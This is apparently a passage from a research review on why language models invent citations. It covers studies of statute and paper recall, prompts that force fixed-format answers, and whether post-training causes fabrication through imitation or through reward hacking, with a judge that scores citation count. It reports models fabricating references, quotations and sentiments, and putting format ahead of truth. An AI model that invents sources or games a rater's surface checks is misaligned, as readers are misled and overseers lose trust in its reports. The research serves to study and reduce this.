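Models seem to recall statutes more easily than court decisions. *NitiBench+* (2026) checked the Thai statutes that 33 models cited from memory, and the best models almost never cited one that doesn't exist. Together, the 33 models invented 19,815 citations. Of these, 16,209 named a law that is not in the statute book, and most of those came from two models, Nemotron 3 Nano and Nemotron 3 Nano Omni. The other 3,606 named a real law but a section it doesn't have. A country has far fewer statutes than court decisions, and people cite the important ones constantly, so the theory of rare facts would predict good recall. A model is also more likely to hit a real section by luck, since a law's sections are numbered in sequence.

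### Recent dates and changing titles

For *GHOSTCITE* (2026), Xu, Qiu and colleagues asked 13 models for references in 40 areas of computer science. They told the models to give exactly 10, 20 or 30 references and not to apologise. Of the 331,809 usable references, 50.3 per cent had no match. The rate ranged from 14 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.1 to 95 per cent for Tencent's Hunyuan-A13B. Some runs used online search through a third-party service, but this made little difference on average.

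The test compared only titles, so a reference with the right title and invented authors counted as valid. Its rates are therefore close to the rates at which models invented entire references, and they leave out most references to real works with wrong details.

The share of references that were invented rose steadily with the date on the reference, from 28 per cent for 2000 to 99 per cent for 2025. Models would be expected to recall new papers poorly, because these have had little time to accumulate mentions and the newest appeared after the models' training text ended. But the models wrote these dates themselves, and a model that tends to give its invented references recent dates would produce the same curve even if it recalled old and new papers equally well.

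A test that names real papers avoids this problem. In *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) gave three models the title and first author of 931 papers and asked for the full reference. The models got 92.7 per cent of the fields right for highly cited older papers, 82.0 per cent for little-cited ones and 65.0 per cent for papers from 2025 and 2026. The models could search the web and nearly always did, so the test doesn't isolate memory, but it does confirm that recent papers are harder.

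Invented references also change more from one run to the next than real ones. For repeated runs of the same request, Xu, Qiu and colleagues calculated a stability score:

stability = 1 − (number of different titles ÷ number of references)

If a model wrote 100 references with 60 different titles, its score would be 0.4. GPT-5 scored 0.51 for its real references and 0.04 for its invented ones. Real references scored higher than invented ones for all 13 models. Larger sets of references tend to contain more repeats, but Hunyuan's results rule out set size as the main explanation for the gap. Nearly all its references were invented, yet its real ones scored 0.35 and its invented ones 0.02.

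The GPT-5.5 experiment supports the same conclusion. According to Mobini and colleagues, 7,334 of the 20,000 low-effort references also appeared in the high-effort lists. Their figures imply that about 89 per cent of these repeated references were verifiable, compared with about 72 per cent of the rest.

One would expect this if a model that remembers no suitable paper spreads its probability over many plausible titles and decoding picks a different one each time. It is some evidence that models often have low confidence in the titles they invent, which must be true if the polish of a citation hides the model's uncertainty. But DeepSeek's invented references had a stability score of 0.23, so some of them came back repeatedly, and getting the same title twice doesn't show that the paper exists.

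### Which details go wrong

For *Where Fake Citations Are Made*, Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026) collected 108,000 references from nine openly available models. They asked each model for 5, 10 or 15 references on each of 50 computer science topics, in each of eight citation styles. An automatic pipeline checked every field against the OpenAlex database and, in doubtful cases, the web. Two experts reviewed 200 of the pipeline's labels and agreed with 93 per cent of them. The researchers also searched inside one model for the sources of the errors.

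Accuracy fell as the lists got longer. Averaged over the nine models, the share of correct titles fell from 45 per cent in lists of five references to 30 per cent in lists of fifteen, and the share of entirely correct references fell from 4.9 to 2.9 per cent. The first two references in a list were the most reliable, which suggests that models start with the papers they recall most accurately. Xu, Qiu and colleagues found no consistent effect of list length, but even their shortest lists had ten references, so most references came after the first two.

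Authors were the least accurate field for every model and every list length. That seems to conflict with Niimi, who found that GPT-4.1 learned titles and first authors earliest and that the year was unrelated to how famous a paper was. Topaz and colleagues, by contrast, found the year almost always right and the authors wrong about half the time. The next table gives the percentage of correct answers for each field in three of the studies.

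| | Chen, Quan and colleagues | Topaz and colleagues | Rao and Callison-Burch |
|---|---|---|---|
| References scored | All, in lists of 15 (average of nine models) | Only real papers with a working identifier | One named paper per request, with web search |
| Title | 30 | Correct by definition | 81 |
| Authors | 9 | 52 | 91 for the first author, 80 for all surnames |
| Year | 31 | 96 | 88 |
| Journal or venue | 24 | 97 | 88 |
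| DOI | 24 | A DOI or PubMed number correct by definition | 76 |

Much of the conflict comes from which references the researchers scored. An invented paper has no true year, so its year counts as wrong in the first column and is left out of the second. In the first column, the year is right about as often as the title. This would happen if a model that recalls a real title usually recalls its year too, which would agree with the 96 per cent in the second column.

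Niimi's field scores come from another selection, the 68 references that were partly wrong. This leaves out the 15 perfect records, in which every year was correct, and all 17 invented references. A reference also had to match a real title to be included, so title scores were bound to be high. The prompt may have affected the years, because Niimi asked for "recent" papers and gave 2023 as the year in the sample entry. Niimi prints four misdescribed references next to the true records, and GPT-4.1 dated all four 2023, although the real papers are from 2020 to 2022. A fifth misdescribed reference, printed separately, is dated 2022. Niimi explains the years as guesses at a typical date for the topic, but copying from the sample would explain the four wrong dates at least as well.

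The rule for matching authors accounts for much of the remaining disagreement. In the search-enabled test, accuracy fell by 11 points when Rao and Callison-Burch required every surname instead of only the first author's, which their prompt had already supplied. Unlike a year, an author list contains several facts, all of which have to be right. If a model gets each name right 90 per cent of the time, independently of the others, it will get all six names in a list right only 53 per cent of the time (0.9⁶).

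But length is only part of the explanation. When Topaz and colleagues found a wrong author list on a real paper, it typically had the correct first author followed by invented co-authors. Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 found real papers equally often, but Opus gave the right authors for 79 per cent of them and Sonnet for only 29 per cent. As with GPT-4o's author lists, a likely reason the first author is more often right is that many citations name only that author, usually with the year. If so, the three rankings are compatible. Models that recall a real paper usually get its title, first author, year and journal right, but are much less likely to get its other authors right.

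Page numbers, like co-authors' names, are probably among the details that models often get wrong. Niimi found that volume and page numbers were unreliable even for well-known papers. In the search-enabled test, page numbers had the largest drop in accuracy when papers were recent, from 93 to 41 per cent.

DOI scores are harder to interpret. In lists of fifteen references, the model Qwen2.5-32B scored 53.5 per cent for DOIs but 40.2 per cent for titles, so at least 13 per cent of its references had a DOI marked correct but a title marked wrong. Chen, Quan and colleagues conclude that the model had memorised unusually many identifiers. Their pipeline may also have accepted some DOIs that belong to a different paper, because it looks up the DOI first.

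### Form without the facts

The *GHOSTCITE* experiment required models to return their references as JSON, a structured data format with a labelled slot for each field. A model's ability to produce valid JSON was a poor guide to whether its references existed. Grok 4 produced valid JSON in 99 per cent of its responses, but 80 per cent of its references were invented. For Phi-4 the figures were 93 and 87 per cent. Across all the models, only half the references were real, while 91 per cent of the responses were well formed, although a small ByteDance model returned valid JSON less than half the time.

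Chen, Quan and colleagues requested references in eight styles, from APA to Vancouver, and found no significant difference in accuracy between them. But every answer had to be in JSON, with the same fields for title, authors, venue, year and DOI, so a model asked for APA never had to write an APA reference. The experiment shows that naming a style in the prompt doesn't change what a model recalls. It provides little evidence about whether models invent more references when they write in a formal style than when they write in ordinary prose.

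Details that depend on one another give better evidence about citation conventions. When GPT-4.1 dated Goodfellow's 2020 article to 2023, it also changed the volume of *Communications of the ACM* from 63 to 66, which is right for a journal with one volume a year. It placed another paper in volume 36 of a conference's proceedings for 2023, which also fits, since the 2020 proceedings are volume 33. The model got facts about each paper wrong but still matched the volume to the year. These are a few printed examples, but they match the pattern in *Varghese*.

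Models reproduce the conventions of a citation more reliably than its details, if the conventions include such rules as well as layout. They retain what many citations share and the details of famous papers. Fine-tuning the base model to follow instructions seems to change this little. In lists of fifteen, Qwen3-30B got 32.5 per cent of titles right before fine-tuning and 34.4 per cent after.

None of this shows that models use the form because it looks authoritative, since most of these tests required complete references and some required a fixed number of them. The invented co-authors are the hardest case to interpret. A model that recalled only the first author could have written that name followed by "et al.", which Topaz and colleagues would have accepted as correct. Most of the wrong author lists instead added people who hadn't written the paper, but the prompt asked for the complete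 reference, which may explain some of the extra names.

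## Experiments on the request: what happens when a format must be filled

In tests of recall, researchers ask a model for references, so the results can't show whether it would have cited anything without being asked. In several other experiments, researchers put similar questions to a model with and without a demand for citations, or with different rules about dates, numbers and format. If models invent citations mainly when a request calls for them, there is less reason to think they do so because citations look authoritative.

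### With and without a demand for citations

In the largest of these experiments, reported in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, Naser (2026) gave ten models 101 topics from structural engineering, climate science, biomedicine and AI, sometimes asking for papers and sometimes only for an explanation of the topic. None of the 3,030 explanations contained a formal citation. This seems to support Naser's conclusion that models invent references because they are asked for them, not from any tendency of their own.

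But the prompts for the explanations told the models "Do NOT cite specific papers, authors, or references", and then repeated the ban. The result shows that models can follow an instruction not to cite. To find out whether they cite by habit, Naser would have needed a question that neither requested nor forbade citations. The software that searched the explanations counted a citation only if it found at least two of three things: an author with a year, a journal or conference name, and a DOI or a volume and page. It would have missed a passing "Smith (2019)".

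The prompts that did ask for papers were just as directive. They required a full title, all the authors, the journal or conference and the year. They also told the models to cite only papers they were confident existed and to list at least eight. A model that could confidently recall only three papers on the fatigue of welded steel could not follow both instructions.

Naser collected 69,557 references and found no confident match for 42 per cent of them, but that share depends on the matching rule and falls to 17 per cent under a looser one. Naser had another model search the web for 75 of the references that passed only the looser rule, and it found 71 to be real, so most references in that group are real papers, some misdescribed.

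The total also includes references that the models did not have to recall. In about half of the prompts that asked for papers, the model had to pick five from a list that Naser supplied. Five papers from each of these 606 lists would come to 3,030 references, and GPT-5-mini gave only 3,555 in the whole experiment. It had the lowest share of unmatched references, 11.4 per cent, but it may have copied most of its matched references from the lists. Naser suggests that the GPT-5 models cite less because they cite only when confident. He may be right, but the lists could also explain the low share of unmatched references.

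One of Naser's comparisons is more robust. All ten models fabricated more when the prompt asked for recent advances, from 2020 to 2025, than when it asked for the most important and influential papers on the same topic. Because the prompt set the period, this result doesn't just reflect a tendency to put recent dates on invented papers, unlike the similar pattern in *GHOSTCITE*.

For *Citation Constraints and Reference Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, Davis and Mahmoud (2026) had Gemini 3, two versions of ChatGPT and Microsoft 365 Copilot write 36 academic documents, some under citation requirements and some without constraints. The stricter the requirements, the more references were invalid or inconsistent. Without constraints, unsupported claims were the more common fault. This suggests that models fabricate references mostly when asked for citations, though the study had only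 nine documents per system. Leaving out the request doesn't make the text more reliable, because an unsupported claim may be just as false as one with an invented source, and it gives the reader no reference to look up.

### Tighter rules and well-formed references

In *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?*, Zhao, Tang and Qian tested which demands in a prompt lead models to invent the most citations. They gave four models 144 questions, such as what evidence supports a certain claim, and asked for a paragraph followed by a reference list with fixed fields. The basic prompt asked for exactly five references. Others added a range of publication years, asked for a survey of the field with eight references, or told the model not to claim access to documents from its training. The last prompt combined all three of these demands. The table gives the percentage of references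 that the researchers could confirm in two databases.

| Prompt | Claude Sonnet | GPT-4o | Qwen 2.5-14B | Llama 3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, five references | 38.1 | 23.5 | 9.0 | 6.8 |
| Limited to certain years | 11.9 | 1.9 | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| Survey, eight references | 47.5 | 20.3 | 2.0 | 3.8 |
| No claims about training documents | 34.9 | 17.5 | 7.8 | 4.5 |
| All three combined | 10.6 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.8 |

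The limit on years did by far the most harm of the three. Every range ended in 2025 and the typical range was five years long, so the models had to cite recent work, which they reproduce least reliably. Their lists still met the prompt's surface requirements, with at most 2.7 per cent of references dated outside the range and almost exactly five entries per list. Nearly every GPT-4o reference had a year within the range, but the researchers could confirm only about one in fifty.

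Claude Sonnet did better on the eight-reference survey than on the basic prompt, so asking for more references was not always harmful. This may be because a survey calls for well-known papers. If so, a demanding request does serious damage mainly when the model has not memorized enough suitable papers.

Some of the references that the researchers could not confirm were real. Between 36 and 61 per cent, depending on the model and prompt, partly matched a real record. The researchers checked 35 of these by hand and found that 16 were fabricated and 4 were real, while 15 remained unclear. If those proportions hold throughout, the fabrication rate ranged from 33 to 75 per cent. All the models ran at temperature zero, so random sampling can't have caused the fabrications.

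The researchers describe three recurring patterns besides author lists recombined from real surnames. The model may name a real venue, such as a leading software engineering conference, for a paper that never appeared there. It may slightly reword the title of a real paper, or give a DOI that has the right syntax but does not resolve.

When the prompt told models not to claim access to training documents, they often left the DOI out or wrote "n/a". So they can leave a field empty. But many real references have no DOI, whereas a reference can hardly do without a title. The missing DOIs are therefore as consistent with imitating real reference lists as with admitting ignorance.

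*Assessing the performance of 8 AI chatbots in bibliographic reference retrieval* (2025) reports an extreme case of filling in a template. Copilot repeated the same ten sets of author names, years, and volume and page details for each of five broad areas of knowledge, changing only the titles and source names to suit the subject. ChatGPT and Gemini more often mixed real names or titles with invented details.

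Web addresses can also be well formed but lead to no page, even when a system can search the web. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) examined the links that models and research agents gave to support their claims. Between 3 and 13 per cent of the links had no record in the Wayback Machine, a large archive of web pages. These had probably never existed, although a few may once have worked, since the archive doesn't hold every page.

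### One question in three formats

None of these experiments isolates the effect of the format, because a request for recent papers also changes what the model has to remember. In *PhantomFill*, Usman (2026) kept the question and the material the same and changed only the form of the answer. The experiment used social media posts rather than citations. The model had to describe how people had reacted to each of 40 invented posts, given figures such as 12,400 likes and 870 replies but not the text of any reply.

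Usman asked for the answer in three formats:

1. In prose, the model wrote two to four sentences and could simply say that it had no replies to go on.
2. In a form with a way out, the model filled in JSON fields. The field for sentiment accepted "insufficient_evidence" as a value, and the model could leave the themes and the quotation empty.
3. In a form without a way out, the model had to choose a sentiment from a closed list, give a minimum number of themes and supply a representative quotation.

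A program scored the forms by checking for definite values where no evidence existed. Another language model judged the prose. The table shows how often each model invented an answer, as a percentage. Most figures are based on 40 trials, so small differences mean little.

| Model | Prose | Form with a way out | Form without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2 | 0 | 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 9 | 13 |
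| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98 | 90 | 90 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55 | 58 | 0 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 88 | 60 | 100 |
| Gemma 4 e4B | 65 | 92 | 100 |
| Mistral 7B | 82 | 100 | 100 |
| Six other open-weight models | 92–100 | 98–100 | 100 |

GPT-5.5 shows the effect most clearly. When it answered in prose, it characterised the missing replies in one of 40 trials. When it filled in a format with an opt-out, it never did. When the format had no opt-out, it invented a reaction every time, typically reporting that opinion was "mixed" and listing three themes. The model had the same information in all three conditions, so lack of knowledge can't explain the difference.

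For most of the other models, the format mattered much less than Usman's summary, "the form itself causes hallucination", suggests. Sonnet and the six models in the last row invented reactions almost every time even in prose, so a form could hardly raise the rate. Only Gemma 4 e4B and Mistral clearly invented more often with both kinds of form than in prose. Haiku, by contrast, invented an answer in more than half of the prose trials, but refused to fill in the form that had no way out and explained why. Opus did the same in 39 of 53 trials.

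These differences don't follow model size or release date. Haiku, the smallest of the three Claude models, and Opus, the largest, both resisted the form that offered no way to opt out, while Sonnet filled it in. Usman infers that resistance depends on how a developer trains each model. That is plausible, but the experiment did not vary training, and outsiders can't see how the three models' training differed.

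### When a form has no honest answer

The 100 per cent figures in the last column of the table partly measure Usman's design. If a field accepts only a list of sentiments, and the evidence supports none of them, any model that fills it in validly must fabricate an answer. The only honest response is to break the format, as Haiku did, but a real application that expects JSON would probably treat that as a failure.

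Usman tried to answer a related objection, that models were only going along with a request and could have refused, by running five open-weight models with *constrained decoding*. This method allows only tokens that fit the form, so the models cannot refuse in prose. They fabricated in 98 to 100 per cent of trials. But if the constraint rules out every honest value for sentiment, we can learn almost nothing about the models from this result.

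The form with an "unknown" option is better evidence, because a model can fill it in both correctly and truthfully. If the model still invents a reaction, the format did not force it to. GPT-5.5 chose "unknown" in all 40 trials. Its invented answers in 100 per cent of trials on the other form therefore show that it put the format first when format and truth conflicted, not that it couldn't recognise missing evidence or preferred to invent. Even with the "unknown" option, the nine open-weight models invented an answer in 60 to 100 per cent of trials and Sonnet did in 90 per cent, so adding that option to a form will not be enough for these models.

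Constrained decoding is more informative when the form lets a model give no answer. The same five open-weight models could now write "insufficient_evidence" for sentiment and leave the themes and quotation empty, but in about 200 trials they never did either. They did write "insufficient_evidence" twelve times in the field for how controversial the post was. One typical answer called the reaction positive, listed three themes, quoted an invented reply, and gave the level of controversy as unknown.

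Usman takes this as a sign that the models notice the option but avoid it when it would leave them without an answer. A simpler explanation is that a high number of likes makes "positive" a likely next word in the sentiment field, while nothing in the post suggests a particular level of controversy. All twelve cases also came from only two of the five models. Under either explanation, the models could produce the honest value but didn't use it where it mattered.

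Usman also tried directly instructing the models not to infer sentiment and to state plainly when there was no data on reactions. In an earlier version of the task, where the models answered in prose, this cut fabrication from 39 to 4 per cent. When the models had to fill in a form with no option for missing data, the instruction made no difference for GPT-5.5 and three open-weight models. Another open-weight model, Phi-4, went from 100 per cent fabrication to zero by leaving every field empty, although the form did not permit that. There were only ten trials per model, but Phi-4's result shows that even a fairly small model can break the format to avoid fabricating if the prompt explicitly tells it not to fabricate.

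OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports a similar conflict in GPT-5.2 Thinking. OpenAI removed the charts from questions about scientific charts and counted how often the model answered anyway. Some prompts had strict rules for the output, such as "Only output an integer", and others were more lenient. The model answered 88.8 per cent of the time under strict rules and 54 per cent under lenient ones. OpenAI concluded that the model had put following instructions ahead of abstaining.

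The older GPT-5.1 Thinking answered about 34 per cent of the time under both strict and lenient rules. A strict format therefore doesn't affect every model the same way, and a newer model can be more susceptible than its predecessor. Format explains only part of the difference between the two models, since GPT-5.2 also invented more answers under lenient rules.

### Fields that can hold a disclaimer

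A second set of questions in *PhantomFill* shows which parts of a form lead a model to invent content. Usman wrote 20 customer support tickets that recorded details such as call length and priority but had no transcript. The form asked for the customer's sentiment, main complaints and a representative quotation. GPT-5.5 again invented nothing when it answered in prose or when the form let it decline to answer, but it invented something in every form without that option.

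The total combines fields with very different results. GPT-5.5 had to choose a sentiment from a closed list, and it invented one in all 20 tickets. It invented complaints in 3 tickets and a quotation in none. The quotation field accepted any text, so the model wrote that no quotation was available. Usman's abstract describes the model quoting "customers it never heard", but these results contain no such quotation.

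The Claude models did not invent a customer's views in any of the formats. When the form had no option for reporting missing data, Haiku and Sonnet refused in prose. Opus returned JSON, which a program could at least read, but used its own layout with a field stating that the data were insufficient. When the tickets did include a transcript, GPT-5.5 and the three Claude models filled in every field correctly, so they weren't refusing out of general caution.

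Sonnet's results differed most between the two subjects. It invented a crowd's mood in 90 per cent of trials but never a customer's. Usman suggests that safety training may discourage attributing invented words to one person more than it discourages summarising a crowd. The demand for a customer's exact words may also have made the missing evidence easier to notice.

Some forms even come with instructions to enter a false value. *SO-Bench* (2025) tests how well models extract information from images into a set structure, and its prompt includes rules for required fields whose values can't be found in the image. If such a field accepts free text, the model should normally enter "#" as a placeholder. If it accepts only values from a closed list and has no default, the model should enter the first value on the list. A reader can tell that "#" means missing information, but can't tell whether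 the first value on a list came from the image or from this rule.

The lack of an honest option can't explain every wrong value in correctly structured output. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026) scores fields whose correct answers are in the source material. Even models that followed the required structure more than 97 per cent of the time got 17 to 31 per cent of the values wrong.

### From sentiment to citations

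References in JSON look like the forms in *PhantomFill*, but the model has to detect a different kind of gap. In *PhantomFill*, the replies are missing from the prompt. When a model cites from memory, nothing in the prompt shows that a title is missing, so the model has to detect the gap in its own memory. GPT-5.5's success with the posts is not evidence that it can do this.

The answers also differ in whether they can reasonably be guessed. A post with 12,400 likes probably did please many people, and a customer who has already called three times may well be frustrated. Usman counts both inferences as fabrication because the evidence doesn't state them, but a reader might accept them as reasonable guesses. A docket number can't be inferred from anything, so a guess at one is almost certainly wrong.

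Most fields in a reference accept free text. A model can write "unknown" for the title or the co-authors, just as GPT-5.5 wrote that no quotation was available, so a lack of room to admit ignorance can't explain an invented title. But a database may accept only whole numbers for the year, volume and first page, which leaves a model no way to add a disclaimer in those fields. OpenAI's instruction "Only output an integer" is the same kind of restriction. Citation styles also restrict what goes in the numeric fields, though only by custom.

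Niimi's test of GPT-4.1 is the closest parallel to a form with optional fields, because the prompt allowed blanks. GPT-4.1 often filled the fields with invented details anyway, as the open-weight models did in *PhantomFill*. It may have been unable to identify which details it lacked, or it may have been biased towards producing a complete reference. The test can't distinguish between these explanations.

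The results of Topaz and colleagues suggest that some resistance to a format carries over to citations. Claude Opus 4.8 rarely invented reactions in *PhantomFill*, and it also declined to give a reference more often than the other models. But Claude Haiku 4.5 refused every form without a way out in *PhantomFill*, yet had the highest share of references without a confident match in Naser's experiment, 57 per cent. Naser's prompts required eight papers, and Haiku mostly supplied them.

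In all these experiments, the request supplies much of the form. Models give as many references as the prompt asks for, from the years it names and with the fields it lists, and they leave citations out when it forbids them. In *Mata v. Avianca*, too, the cases came only on request. But the request doesn't determine whether a model that lacks the facts will fill in the form or leave it incomplete. GPT-5.5, Opus and Sonnet handled identical forms differently, which suggests that the models themselves differ, probably in their training.

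## How post-training changes the habit of citing

Post-training could teach a model to invent citations in two ways. On the *imitation account*, the example answers in supervised fine-tuning may cite works the model never memorised, so it may learn what such an answer looks like without learning the facts in it. On the *reward account*, if raters in preference optimisation like to see sources but don't look them up, an invented citation gets as much reward as a real one. Fabrication would then be a form of *reward hacking*, which means scoring well on a measure without achieving the aim it stands for. Only the reward account implies that models use the form of a citation because it looks authoritative.

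### Guesses learned from unfamiliar examples

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, asked what a model learns from an example whose answer it doesn't know. Suppose an example names the birthplace of an obscure painter. A base model that has read about the painter can easily connect the question to the answer. A model that hasn't must memorise the fact from scratch, which is slow. But it can improve on all such examples at once by learning what kind of answer they have. Kang and colleagues call the result an intelligent "blind guess":

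P_unf = the distribution P that minimises Σ L(P, sᵢ)

The sum runs over the unfamiliar examples. L is the penalty that training applies when the model answers with the probabilities P, and sᵢ is the target answer (or the reward rule) for example i. P doesn't depend on the question, so the model makes the same guess for every unfamiliar question. In supervised fine-tuning, the penalty is lowest when the guess matches the frequencies in the examples. If the target answer cites a paper in 90 of 100 unfamiliar examples and is "I don't know of any" in the other 10, the best guess is to cite a paper 90 per cent of the time.

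To test this, the researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 7B, a small open model, on multiple-choice exam questions. In one version, the target answers to unfamiliar questions were spread evenly over A, B, C and D, and in another they were half B and half C. The less familiar the subject of a new question, the more closely each model's answers followed the pattern it had been trained on for unfamiliar questions. The second model drifted towards B and C, although nothing about the new questions favoured those letters.

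The researchers then trained models on trivia questions, varying the answers. They measured how unfamiliar each question was by sampling twelve answers from the base model and counting the wrong ones. A model trained on the correct answer to every question gave more wrong answers as new questions became less familiar. When the researchers changed the answers to the unfamiliar training questions to "I don't know", the model increasingly gave that reply instead. Another model was trained on just as many "I don't know" answers, but they weren't reserved for unfamiliar questions, and how often it gave that reply didn't depend on how familiar a question was. Training on "I don't know" answers therefore helps only if they are attached to questions that are unfamiliar to that particular model.

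Rewards had a similar effect. In reinforcement learning, the researchers gave 2 points for a correct answer and took away 3 for a wrong one. The models guessed on unfamiliar questions if abstaining also lost them 3 points, but abstained if it scored 0. This is because a random guess among four options scores 0.25 × 2 − 0.75 × 3 = −1.75 points on average, which is better than −3 but worse than 0. If abstaining scores 0, answering has a higher expected score only when the model is more than 60 per cent likely to be right.

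These experiments did not involve citations, but the result might carry over. A model trained on examples that cite works unfamiliar to it can learn that such answers end with authors, a title, a journal and a year, but not which ones. A blind guess ignores the question, but invented references usually suit their topic, so the formula doesn't quite describe them. GPT-4.1, for example, put its non-existent marketing paper in a real marketing journal. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that their account covers entirely unfamiliar questions and that many real questions are partly familiar.

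### A request for sources, before and after post-training

Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, compared open models at successive stages of post-training. The study was pre-registered, so its hypotheses and planned analysis were public before any model answered a question.

The 900 questions cover US federal case law, scientific papers and medical research in equal numbers. A third concern well-known works, which a good model should remember. Another third concern real but obscure works, with between 2 and 49 citations. The remaining 300 concern works that don't exist, so any citation in reply is fabricated. Naboulsi searched several databases to make sure that no real work closely resembled the invented ones.

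Twelve checkpoints, or saved versions of a model, answered every question. They come from three families: Tülu 3 at two sizes, which the Allen Institute for AI built on Meta's Llama 3.1, and the institute's own OLMo 2. Each family has a base model, a version after supervised fine-tuning, one after preference optimisation and a final release. The questions came with four prompts:

1. The question alone.
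2. The question with a request for at least two academic citations.
3. The question with a request for at least three thorough paragraphs and no mention of sources.
4. The question with a statement that uncertainty is better than a wrong citation.

This produced 43,200 answers, all at temperature zero. An answer counted as fabricated if it had at least one fabricated citation, so an answer with no citations counted as clean.

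Asking the post-trained models for citations raised the estimated share of fabricated answers from 34 to 74 per cent. Longer answers have more room for citations, but length can explain only part of the increase, because asking for three paragraphs gave a share of only 45 per cent. In the three base models, asking for citations lowered the share from 9 per cent to less than 1 per cent.

Naboulsi found that the three base models mostly stopped citing under this prompt. Their low figure is not evidence of caution, because a base model may not treat the request as an instruction at all. The figure of 34 per cent doesn't show how often these models would cite unprompted in ordinary conversation, because the questions concern particular works or cases and so invite a citation on their own.

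A fourth base model, Qwen2.5-72B from the Chinese company Alibaba, behaved quite differently. The request for citations raised its share of fabricated answers from 48 to 72 per cent. The reason is unknown, but Alibaba may have included many questions and answers in the model's training text, in which case the label "base" would be a poor guide to how it behaves. Naboulsi added this model later, with its post-trained version and one more Llama model, under a rule fixed before collecting their answers. With all fifteen checkpoints included, the share of fabricated answers from post-trained models still rose from 35 to 75 per cent.

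The exact percentages are uncertain. A language model with web search classified citations as real or fabricated, and a hand check of 150 citations found that it caught about 78 per cent of the fabrications and that about 78 per cent of the citations it called fabricated really were. The original procedure also counted any citation matched by a database search as real, until a hand check found that 8 of 20 such citations were fabricated. Without correcting for this, the request for citations raises fabrication from 32 to 57 per cent instead of from 34 to 74. The request for a long answer gives about 45 per cent either way, so asking for citations raises fabrication by 13 to 28 percentage points more than asking for length does.

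### More citations from much the same memory

An answer can contain a fabricated citation only if it cites something, so its chance of being fabricated is a product:

P(fabricated) = P(cites) × P(fabricated | cites)

Naboulsi reports how often each checkpoint cited and how often it fabricated citations, with all four prompts combined. Dividing the fabrication rate by the citation rate approximates the last term. The table shows percentages.

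| | Base | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference optimisation | Final release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Tülu 3 8B**: answers that cite | 21 | 62 | 80 | 80 |
| Answers with a fabricated citation | 9 | 36 | 51 | 53 |
| Fabricated, among those that cite | 44 | 57 | 63 | 65 |
| **Tülu 3 70B**: answers that cite | 19 | 67 | 84 | 84 |
| Answers with a fabricated citation | 9 | 29 | 41 | 41 |
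| Fabricated, among those that cite | 48 | 42 | 48 | 48 |
| **OLMo 2 13B**: answers that cite | 5 | 55 | 76 | 76 |
| Answers with a fabricated citation | 3 | 34 | 49 | 49 |
| Fabricated, among those that cite | 62 | 62 | 64 | 63 |

Base models seldom cite, but in the two larger models, an answer that did cite was about as likely to contain a fabrication before post-training as after. Almost all of the rise in fabrications in these models came from citing more often. In the smallest model, the share of citing answers that contained a fabrication rose from 44 to 65 per cent, but those answers also came to hold more citations each, and every additional citation is another chance of a fabrication.

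This resolves an apparent conflict with Chen, Quan and colleagues, who found that instruction tuning left the accuracy of a Qwen model's references almost unchanged. They requested lists of five to fifteen references, so the model had to cite both before and after tuning. They measured the accuracy of the references given, whereas most of the change in Naboulsi's three families was in whether models gave references at all. They also used a Qwen base model, and Qwen2.5-72B responded to a request for citations much as post-trained models do.

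The table also shows that between 60 and 68 per cent of the total rise in fabricated answers had happened by the end of supervised fine-tuning, before these models received any reward for pleasing raters. This timing favours imitation as the explanation. Preference optimisation added another 12 to 16 percentage points, and the final stage added almost nothing. Reward could still explain the smaller rise during preference optimisation. It might even explain some of the earlier rise, if the example answers came from another model that had already learned to please raters.

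Another, simpler explanation is that supervised fine-tuning teaches models to follow instructions, so a model that can't look anything up will invent sources when someone asks for them. It will do this even if none of its training examples contained an unfamiliar citation. Naboulsi didn't vary the example answers, so the study can't distinguish the blind guess that Kang and colleagues describe from simply following instructions.

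Models also follow instructions that discourage citing. Adding one sentence to the prompt, to the effect that uncertainty was better than a wrong citation, reduced the share of all answers that cited anything from 68 to 32 per cent. On obscure works, the share of fabricated answers fell from 29 to 8 per cent.

### The failed prediction about obscure works

Naboulsi had predicted that post-training would increase fabrication most for obscure works. A model is more likely to recall well-known works correctly. When it can't recall an obscure one, it can still produce a citation that looks acceptable, and training that rewards such answers should make this more common.

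The results did not support the prediction that post-training would increase fabrication more steeply for obscure works than for well-known ones. For obscure works, the estimated share of fabricated answers rose from 5 per cent in the base models to 57 per cent in the final releases, but the rise for well-known works was about as steep in relative terms. Each stage of post-training multiplied the odds of fabrication by 2.4, with an extra factor of only 1.09 for obscure works, a difference that could easily be chance. With twelve checkpoints, the study had a 73 per cent probability of detecting an effect of the predicted size, which is too low to rule one out. With fifteen checkpoints, the probability rose to 83 per cent and the extra factor was 0.93, slightly opposite to the predicted direction.

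This counts against the idea that models fabricate selectively, when they detect that a question is hard and that a fake would pass. It is weaker evidence against the reward account in general, because if raters like sources in answers to every kind of question, training would teach a model to cite in all of them, and fabrication would rise everywhere. Naboulsi mentions this general tendency as a possible reading but does not count it as evidence.

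Across all twelve checkpoints, asking for citations raised the raw fabrication rate from 16 to 45 per cent on well-known works, but only from 55 to 61 per cent on works that don't exist. Perhaps a model that remembers one relevant work can answer correctly when it isn't asked for citations, but has to invent something when it is asked for a second one. On the non-existent works, asking for a long answer led to more fabrication, at 68 per cent, than asking for citations.

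### A judge that counts citations

To test whether a careless evaluator would favour post-trained models, Naboulsi built a simple judge that never checks whether a citation exists. It uses four surface features of an answer: the number of citations, how well they follow a standard format, how plausible the author names look, and how plausible the journal or court names look. Naboulsi trained the judge on Tülu 3 answers, then used it to compare 3,600 pairs of OLMo 2 answers, with one answer in each pair from the base model and the other from the final release. The judge chose the final release in 86 per cent of pairs.

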